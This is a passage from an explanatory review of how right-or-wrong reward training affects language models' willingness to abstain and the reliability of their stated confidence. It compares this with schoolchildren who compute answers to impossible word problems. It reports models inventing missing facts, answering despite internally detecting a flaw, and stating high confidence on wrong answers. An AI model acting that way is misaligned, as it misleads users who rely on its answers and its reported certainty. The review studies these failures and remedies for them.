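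This unevenness matters for the fourth premise. An unsolved problem is often recognizable as unsolved, and the training text contains many passages where writers say that nobody knows the answer. A medical question with the patient's description removed still looks like an exam question with options to choose from. A model could handle unsolved problems well and fail at these medical questions whatever its reward had been.

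### The 24% drop and where it comes from

AbstentionBench found that training for reasoning reduces abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
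| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other, an average of 24. Both reasoning models also did worse on unanswerable mathematics and science questions, the fields where their reasoning training had been most intensive. They often made up the missing facts.

These two models learned to reason by imitating written reasoning traces, in the first case those of DeepSeek-R1, rather than through RLVR of their own. A trace that ends in a correct answer doesn't show the model how to abstain, so imitation alone could remove abstention, as supervised fine-tuning on reference answers did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The models may also have picked up a habit from the traces that the original model had learned through RLVR, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

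Tülu 3 offers a better test of RLVR because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

| Stage | 8B accuracy | 8B recall | 70B accuracy | 70B recall |
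|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

RLVR lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues report this as a degradation, and the direction fits the hypothesis, but the drops are tiny compared with 24 points. Because the judge is imperfect, differences this small could easily be noise.

 

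This RLVR stage also changed accuracy by at most 1 point, so it may have been too light to have much effect. Shi and colleagues saw abstention almost vanish. Earlier preference training can't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already had several rounds of it and still fell to 0% abstention on two of their three sets. The difference more likely comes from their narrower scoring, the instruction they attached to each question, and their greater amount of mathematics training.

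Preference training raised recall by 10 points at both sizes, far more than RLVR lowered it. That counts against the fifth premise, that nothing else in training offsets the bias. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, which also supplies some of AbstentionBench's questions. It also doesn't extend to questions whose context is missing necessary facts, where the 8B model ended up with lower recall than the base model. Most of that loss came during supervised fine-tuning, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

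OpenAI's o1, an early commercial reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and did better than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise sets. OpenAI hasn't released the stages between the two models, but a reasoning model evidently doesn't have to lose 20 points.

### Detecting the flaw and answering anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't detect the problem, or because it detects the problem and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of the second. When the judge could read the reasoning as well as the final reply, it found more expressions of doubt, many of them followed by a definite answer.

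In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable problems. They told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the SUM problems. On the easier UMWP problems, they abstained on 31% to 82%.

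In some failures, the model made up a missing fact and solved the problem, for example by adding a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. In the others, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. On one problem, which used the symbol ⊗ for an operation without defining it, the model wrote that there might not be enough information, then raised the possibility that the operation was associative, and kept returning to the same points.

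The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it replied "I don't know" at one of these points. They also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and it often gave the correct reason. But that request tells the model that the question is flawed, so the result shows that it can find a flaw when told there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

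In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only the model's internal activations, not its written output. They used 2,000 pairs of problems for training and 200 pairs to choose the best layer of the model. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models, compared with 50% for guessing on a balanced set.

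The activations therefore carry information about whether a problem can be solved. The claim that models "err knowingly" is stronger, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, including traces of o3-mini's rewriting. The rise in accuracy may also have a simpler cause, since each prediction averages over all the tokens so far, and averaging more tokens reduces noise. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest a weak signal, because at the interruption points the models were less confident in "I don't know" in the cases where they later failed to abstain.

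Still, acting on the signal helped. Their remedy monitors the activations during reasoning and steers the model toward abstaining when a problem looks unsolvable, without retraining it. On SUM, abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest. None of the five models lost more than 2.5 points of accuracy on SUM's answerable problems. Shi and colleagues' instruction-tuned models also quickly learned to abstain. Together, these results suggest that the models already had much of the ability and that training had left it unused.

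### Longer reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps a model notice a missing fact by cutting off s1.1's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on spoiled GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. They ended the reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:", which may have prompted a definite answer, though the same words appeared at every length.

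o1's recall showed no steady trend as reasoning effort increased. On spoiled graduate-level science questions, it was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On spoiled GSM8K problems, it was about 95% at every setting. Spoiling a GSM8K problem meant deleting everything before the final question, which left little except something like "How many did she have left?" and made the flaw easy to notice.

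Ending a model's reasoning early can also increase abstention. Liu and colleagues tried Dynasor-CoT, a method meant to save computing time by stopping once intermediate answers agree. With it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 56% of the unanswerable SUM problems, up from 21%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 70% to 63%. Part of the gain probably came from runs that would otherwise have hit the token limit. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from rewarding brevity.

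These experiments vary how long a finished model reasons, so they are only indirect evidence about RLVR. But RLVR teaches many models to reason at length, and the longer reasoning could make them abstain less even if RLVR had no direct effect on the final decision to answer or abstain.

### Frontier models in 2026

All of these experiments used models that newer ones had overtaken by 2026. The most regular figures for newer models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. The questions have answers, so the test measures what a model does when it lacks knowledge, as in the village ledger example, but not how it handles missing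 facts or false premises.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partial answers. A rate of 80% means that when the model did not give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one four times out of five.

In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on the benchmark, 13. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the test, at 57%. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reported that its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore got about 57 right. Of the other 43, it got about 37 wrong and abstained or answered partially on only 6, which is a strong tendency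 to guess for one of the best models of its time.

By the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% right, but its score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Fable 5.1 would rank above Carbon if there were no penalty for errors, but Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for each wrong answer is a little more than half a point.

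The new version has a different set of questions, so these rates are not strictly comparable with those from April. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the best score's rise from 13 to 54 in about a year, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could already answer, which lowered most scores.

A low hallucination rate can also come from abstaining too readily. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that does no extended reasoning, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. In November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it scored below the top three models and so must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

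So some frontier models still habitually guess, while others have largely stopped, at least on questions about obscure facts. The figures come from finished models, so they can't show which stage of training made the difference. But they are strong evidence that a highly capable reasoning model doesn't have to guess.

Models still have more trouble with flawed requests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six frontier models that take images as well as text, using 6,069 pictures paired with instructions for a robot. On average, the models abstained 41.3% of the time when an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, a kind of false premise, and 2.6% of the time when an instruction could refer to more than one object. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning effort, the same pattern s1.1 had shown a year earlier on word problems.

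## Schoolchildren who compute answers to impossible problems

School arithmetic is the closest human counterpart to training on checkable questions, because almost every problem has one answer and a teacher marks each pupil's work right or wrong. Researchers have been giving children problems with no answer since at least 1980, when a team at IREM, a mathematics-teaching institute in Grenoble, France, published a short report on the subject.

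### The age of the captain

In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* ("How old is the captain?"), the Grenoble IREM's "Elémentaire" team (1980) asked 97 pupils the age of a captain whose boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. The pupils were in the second and third years of French primary school, so mostly 7 to 9 years old. Of them, 76 (78%) worked out an age from the two numbers.

The team had expected children to check whether the facts fitted the question. It wrote six more absurd problems and gave them to 13 classes. In one, a sheepfold holds 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and the pupil must find the shepherd's age. In another, a child has 4 lollipops in one pocket and 9 caramels in the other, and the question is how old the child's father is. After each problem, the team asked what the pupil thought of it. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* gives these results:

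| Response | Years 2–3 (171 pupils) | Years 4–5 (118 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age and expressed no doubt | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Gave an age but expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Said the question could not be answered | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Left it blank | 8 (5%) | 3 (3%) |

84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones calculated an age. Many of them had paid some attention to the story. One class of 28 pupils received two absurd problems in a row. In the first, 10 of 36 sheep fall off a boat, and the pupils had to find the captain's age. In the second, a classroom has 7 rows of 4 tables, and they had to find the teacher's age. Nine pupils said they could not solve the first problem and then calculated that the teacher was 28. One of them, Peter, found the second problem less silly.

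Another pupil tried different operations on the shepherd problem. Adding gave 130 and subtracting gave 120, both of which seemed too old, but dividing 125 by 5 gave 25, which seemed all right. The pupil knew enough about the ages of shepherds to choose between operations, but didn't use that knowledge to question the problem.

The problems soon spread. Stella Baruk, a French mathematics teacher, named a 1985 book after the captain and used such problems to attack how schools taught mathematics. The Swiss psychologist Kurt Reusser helped make the shepherd problem known abroad. Decades later, Kaplinsky tried it informally in a classroom and concluded in *How old is the shepherd* that the often-quoted figure of three in four schoolchildren giving a number still held.

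### Problems with a subtler flaw

The captain problem is so odd that some pupils may take it for a joke. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Brian Greer and a Belgian group around Lieven Verschaffel and Erik De Corte used problems that look ordinary. The Belgian group gave 75 fifth-graders, aged 10 and 11, ten pairs of problems during a mathematics lesson. Pupils could solve one problem in each pair with simple arithmetic, but the other required some thought about the situation. For example, Steve buys 4 planks of 2.5 metres each and wants to know how many 1-metre planks he can get from them. Multiplying gives 10, but each plank yields only two 1-metre planks, so he gets 8.

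Very few pupils took such facts into account, and Greer found much the same among 13- and 14-year-olds. Researchers in several countries replicated the result. In Japan, for example, Yoshida, Verschaffel and De Corte gave the Belgian test to 91 fifth-graders (*Realistic considerations in solving problematic word problems*, 1997).

The plank problem does have an answer, so writing 10 is not a failure to abstain. But a pupil who writes 10, like one who gives the captain's age, picks an operation that suits the numbers without checking whether it suits the situation.

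### Why pupils give a number

One explanation is that pupils stop trying to make sense of the problem. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual account of solving a word problem, in which a pupil first pictures the situation and then turns that picture into mathematics. A pupil in a hurry can skip the picture and go straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation. This often gives the right answer on ordinary school problems, so the pupil gets the mark and has little reason to change. Alan Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education, called the habit "suspension of sense-making" in 1991.

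French-speaking researchers put more weight on what pupils think the teacher wants. Guy Brousseau used the term "didactic contract" for the unspoken obligations between teacher and pupil about what is to be learned. Schubauer-Leoni and Ntamakiliro (1994) explain in *La construction de réponses à des problèmes impossibles* that under this contract, the teacher sets legitimate problems that have an answer and confirms whether the pupil has found it. Yves Chevallard developed the idea in response to the Grenoble report, arguing that under the usual contract, it isn't the pupil's job to decide whether a question is legitimate. One Grenoble pupil wrote that the captain was 26, then added that the problem was fine but the connection between sheep and a captain was unclear. On Chevallard's view, this pupil isn't confused, because the lesson required the answer and the pupil commented only because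 the researchers asked.

Another child in the Grenoble report calculated their own age as 20 from a problem about pencils in a pocket. When the adult pointed out that this was wrong, the child agreed but blamed the adult for not giving the right numbers.

Pupils may also recognize that the question is flawed and answer it anyway. Rémi Brissiaud concluded in 1988 that all pupils sense something wrong with an insoluble problem, but that some cannot bring themselves to reject it. This fits better with the didactic contract, which would explain why they comply, than with the idea that pupils never form a picture of the situation. Written answers alone can't show which explanation is right, because a pupil who notices nothing and a pupil who notices but complies both write 36.

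### What pupils said afterwards

Schubauer-Leoni and Ntamakiliro individually interviewed 22 pupils aged 10 and 11 in Geneva. Each pupil first solved two ordinary school problems. The researchers then asked for the area of a field with 87 rows of 150 lettuces, and finally for the age of a teacher whose class had 12 boys and 15 girls.

All 22 pupils calculated an answer to the lettuce problem, 16 of them by multiplying, although their teachers had expected them to spot the trick at once. On the last problem, 16 pupils gave 27 as the teacher's age, three wrote that nobody could know, and three left the page blank.

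The researchers describe four of the interviews in detail. Sam, who had top marks in mathematics, said that the lettuce problem was impossible if the answer had to be in metres, because it gave no measurements, but he then settled on 13,050, "the area of the lettuces". He immediately rejected the problem about the teacher's age. Another pupil, Elv, wrote "27 years" without showing surprise. When the interviewer later asked what he thought of classmates who said the problem was impossible, he decided that they were right, since the class could stay the same size while the teacher got older, and crossed out his answer. Vap, who had low marks, also knew that teachers of different ages could have the same class, but she kept 27 because, she said, she would otherwise not have found anything.

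The interviews give some support to both explanations. Vap went along with a question she doubted. Elv may not have noticed the flaw until the interviewer suggested it, and then he explained it well. The researchers chose these four to illustrate different reactions, so the interviews don't show how common each one is.

*I added the numbers, it's math!* (Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss, 2018) tested whether the setting mattered. The researchers gave 48 third- and fourth-graders at a bilingual school in Berlin five ordinary and five nonsensical problems, alternating between the two kinds. Half the pupils took the test in a mathematics class and half in a language class, where its cover labelled it a problem-solving test. On average, pupils calculated answers to 2.87 of the five nonsensical problems in the mathematics class and 2.33 in the language class. This gap could easily be due to chance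 (p = 0.27). The researchers told both groups to leave nothing blank, which probably encouraged them to write a number.

In group interviews after the test, one pupil in the mathematics class explained that in a maths test "we have to answer every question". Another had added the numbers but saw the absurdity as soon as the researcher read the problem aloud. In the language class, one pupil had started to calculate, then reread the question and crossed out the calculation.

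### Hints and lessons

The Grenoble team asked pupils what they thought of each problem, which gave them a chance to object, but most of the younger ones still gave an age and expressed no doubt. Elv changed his mind only after a more specific hint, that other children had rejected the same problem.

Meeting unsolvable problems doesn't seem to be enough to make pupils reject them either. The nine Grenoble pupils had just refused one absurd problem when they calculated an answer to the next, and Molina and colleagues' pupils kept calculating although half the test made no sense. Direct teaching appears to work better. Schubauer-Leoni and Ntamakiliro cite experiments by Giosuè (1992), who found that the most effective remedy was to make impossible problems an explicit part of lessons. They don't say whether his pupils then began to doubt solvable problems. The question matters because Shi and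 colleagues' models lost a little accuracy on ordinary problems after training that included unanswerable ones.

### The same problems given to language models

Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Each model answered every problem five times. Beyond the problem itself, the researchers told each model only that it was solving a mathematical word problem. One of them read and classified all 7,175 answers instead of comparing them with a key.

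The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 ordinary problems every time. Another 27 problems lacked necessary information or described something impossible. Each of the five models declined to answer these in about a third of cases, mostly when the question clearly had nothing to do with the numbers, as in the captain problem. In 29% of cases, o3 calculated an answer from the given numbers without mentioning the flaw. GPT-5 changed the problem or added an assumption in 24% of cases. The researchers accepted these replies, but they would have failed under Shi and colleagues' stricter scoring.

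The researchers also report results for 39 classic problems from education research, including the captain and the planks. The share of acceptable answers was 51% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 72% for GPT-4.1 and about 80% for both o3 and GPT-5. o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models and GPT-4.1 isn't, so if training for reasoning produced forced closure, we might have expected GPT-4.1 to score higher than they did. The results are weak evidence against the hypothesis, because about half of the problems have a correct answer that takes some real-world knowledge to find, and a better reasoner should find more of them. Discussions of the other problems may also have been in the models' training data. Gustave Flaubert sent his sister a version of the captain problem in 1841, and people have been discussing it in print for decades.

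SVAMP, a widely used set of arithmetic problems, better illustrates how a system could learn the habit from training data. Strohmaier and colleagues picked 100 of its problems at random and found nine that made no sense, though each had a number as its answer key. They also cite a 2021 analysis of two older sets, in which AI systems correctly answered 60% to 80% of problems even with the question deleted. A system could therefore solve most problems in those sets without reading what they asked for, much like a pupil who goes straight to the numbers.

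Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models don't make sense of word problems at all, partly because they produce text one token at a time. But models also produce text this way when they correctly refuse to guess the captain's age. Strohmaier and colleagues also suggest that a model's output is its whole process, with nothing hidden to analyse. Liu and colleagues' results count against this, because they could often use probes to detect from a model's internal activations whether a problem was solvable.

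### How far the comparison holds

Schools and developers both choose problems that have an answer. The Grenoble team looked through French textbooks published since 1870 and found a problem which stated that the French armies had won 624 victories in 26 years and asked for the number won each year. A pupil who points out that victories don't come at a steady rate understands the situation better than the textbook's writer did, but is still expected to answer 24.

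Marking by teachers is similar too, although a teacher has more freedom than a program. Verschaffel, De Corte and Borghart (1997) gave future teachers a test of 14 word problems, half of them problematic. Strohmaier and colleagues cite the study as a case of teachers approving unrealistic answers. In *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling*, Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues (2010) review work by researchers who argue that traditional word problems discourage pupils from thinking about the situation described.

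But a teacher can also recognize a good answer that nobody planned for, even one that a program checking for a stored number would mark wrong. Wu, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, describes a fifth-grade exam in Nanchong, China, that used the captain problem to test critical thinking. One pupil replied that the captain must be at least 18, because minors can't legally operate a vessel.

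Social expectation has no exact equivalent in RLVR. Elv dropped his answer as soon as he learned that other children had rejected the problem, so whatever had held him back was easy to remove. Shi and colleagues' models were explicitly allowed to abstain, but rarely did so after standard training. Like Vap, some models express doubt while reasoning and then give a definite answer, but this resemblance doesn't show a common cause. A child may worry about looking foolish, while a model may give a final answer because training made that the most probable way for its text to end.

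Children also get far less practice than models. A child who solves ten word problems on each of 180 school days a year will have done 10,800 after six years, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. In Grenoble, older children did much better than younger ones, though they should have done worse if practice on solvable problems were all that mattered. Molina and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Hendrik Radatz in which calculated answers to nonsensical problems were most common around the third and fourth grades. As children grow older, they seem to pick up something that works against the habit, perhaps general knowledge or the confidence to object.

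De Corte and Verschaffel concluded in 1983 that 6- and 7-year-olds didn't yet know what a well-formed problem was. These children had barely begun school arithmetic, so practice can hardly explain why children that age accept ill-formed problems.

The tests in Grenoble, Belgium and Geneva all involved children who had been through ordinary schooling, with no comparison group taught differently. They show that many pupils calculate answers to impossible problems, but they can't show that being given solvable problems at school is the cause. The evidence about cause is stronger for models, because Shi and colleagues could train the same model twice and change only the questions and their answer keys.

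## Confidence and accuracy after training on right-or-wrong rewards

A model that answers every question can still warn its user by saying how sure it is, as in "My best guess is 7, but I'm only 40% confident." Training a model to always give a definite answer therefore does less harm if its stated confidence is reliable, and more harm if the training also makes it sound certain.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a weak model can be well calibrated if its stated confidence is low. It also differs from abstention, which is the decision not to answer. A calibrated model may answer every question and leave the user to ignore answers below a chosen confidence.

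Researchers mostly use three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − mean confidence in the band|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

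Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The second model has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is always 100%, its ECE equals its error rate, so its ECE falls as it gets more questions right, even though its confidence stays at 100%.

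### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten confidence bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". This method works with any model, including those whose developers keep the internals secret.

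A second way to measure confidence uses the probability that the model assigns to each token as it writes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged these probabilities over the final answer and found them very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so it gave the final answer's tokens probabilities close to 1. The average still separated right from wrong answers better than any other method they tried on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.72.

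The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. If 14 of 20 attempts agree, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes 20 times as much computing as asking once, and a model that repeats the same mistake will look confident.

### The same model before and after training

Concern about calibration predates RLVR. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated before preference training and poorly calibrated after it. The paper gives the earlier ECE as 0.7, presumably a percentage, which would be 0.007 on the scale used here. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which preference-trained models were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. Preference training alone can therefore make a finished reasoning model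 overconfident, and the damage may depend on whether researchers measure stated confidence or token probabilities.

Damani and colleagues avoided the first problem by starting from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one run they trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. In a second run they used 15,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and they asked the model to state its confidence only during testing.

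| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |

According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but ECE worsened only outside the training domain and improved inside it. After training on HotpotQA, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37. On the six other sets, it got 46% wrong and had an ECE of 0.46. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both. A model that always reported 100% confidence would produce exactly these figures. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of about 93% before training, assuming the model was overconfident in every confidence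 band. So training probably raised stated confidence everywhere, and ECE fell inside the domain because accuracy rose faster. The confidence scores lost little usefulness, since the base model's AUROC was only 0.54.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also found that after three models were trained on mathematics, their expected calibration error fell on mathematics and rose on other reasoning and factual questions. The rise was negligible for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.49 to 0.50, but large for Qwen3-8B, from 0.34 to 0.48. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those questions also fell by 4 points, which accounts for less than a third of the increase in its calibration error.

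Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B during training on the mathematics collection that Shi and colleagues used. The model's mean confidence on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The calibration errors reported with these figures match the paper's token-probability results, so confidence was probably calculated from token probabilities. Confidence measured this way can rise simply because the model's wording becomes less varied.

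To stop gains in accuracy from hiding overconfidence, Ma and colleagues added positive calibration error, which counts only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy. These are their averages over five mathematics tests, before and after training:

| Confidence read from | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
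| The model's statement | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The same training made the model more overconfident by one reading and less overconfident by the other. (By the paper's formula, positive calibration error is part of ECE and can't exceed it, but some of the reported values do, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.) After training, the model's confidence was also less useful for identifying wrong answers. This fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm because it appears in both readings.

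It is less clear why training has this effect. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct answer whether the model states 55% or 100% confidence, so it doesn't directly favour high confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the reward anyway, because any policy that maximizes it puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their claim is too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses gets the same reward. A simpler possibility is that correct answers tend to sound assertive, and training reinforces their tone along with their reasoning.

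### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

Yoon and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two of factual questions and four of difficult multiple-choice questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

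On the trivia set TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had similar accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%), but their ECEs were 0.129 and 0.042. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. On the other factual set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than GLM-4, with an ECE of 0.209 against 0.246, even though its accuracy was 7 points lower.

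Six of the 36 comparisons are doubtful because the published tables give Qwen3's thinking mode and QwQ, a different model, identical figures in every column. One set is almost certainly a mistake. The likely error also weakens the paper's argument based on comparing Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off.

The other experiments on the cause are more convincing. Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at regular points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while ordinary models generally didn't. The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. Removing the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retracted raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing its explicit assessment of its confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing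 phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC, because the model then mostly used two confidence levels and sorted its answers between them fairly well.

The researchers also showed ordinary models three examples of this kind of reasoning, with no further training. GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Exploring alternatives seems to help calibration regardless of how a model came to do it. But making the reasoning models continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration.

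Mei and colleagues tested four commercial reasoning models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated a confidence above 85% for wrong answers. The researchers also varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose and ECE got worse.

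On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 points between low and high effort and Claude's by 2. Because all these answers were wrong, their ECE equals the model's average confidence, so longer reasoning made the models more confident without making their answers correct.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's earlier reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked the copy to find flaws before stating its confidence. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident.

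### How both sets of results can be true

Yoon and colleagues compare finished models, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, learned to reason by imitating another model's traces rather than through RLVR. The ordinary models in the comparison had also been trained to follow instructions, often using human preferences, and that training may have made them overconfident. A model could therefore become more overconfident under RLVR and still be better calibrated than a typical chat model.

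The studies also differ greatly in how much their models reason. Damani and colleagues' trained model wrote an average of only 92 tokens on HotpotQA, and Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, so neither model had much room to consider alternatives. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reconsidering the question matters more than reflecting on confidence.

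RLVR may therefore have two opposite effects on calibration. It can raise confidence directly, and it can teach a model to reason at length, which gives the model more chances to find reasons for doubt. The closest thing to a test of both effects is Lee and Lee's experiment on their third model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Further training with RLVR on mathematics raised its ECE on other subjects from 0.44 to 0.53. But its accuracy also fell from 46.0% to 40.5%, which matches more than half of the rise in ECE, so the direct evidence that RLVR makes a long reasoner more confident is weak.

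Question difficulty explains much of the remaining disagreement. Reasoning can correct a mistake in a science problem, in which case the added confidence is justified, but it can't retrieve a fact the model never learned. On such a question, more reasoning may only produce arguments for the model's first guess. Yoon and colleagues' factual questions were easier than SimpleQA's, and all their models answered between 45% and 83% of them correctly.

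There is fairly good evidence that training small models with a right-or-wrong reward makes their stated confidence less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. The broader claim that reasoning models are worse calibrated than ordinary ones has little support.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers can repair the reward by making confidence count. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring a stated probability that gives the best expected score to someone who states the true one. The Brier score is an example. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

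reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose a model's answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the model states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. In general, with a true chance p and a stated confidence q,

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

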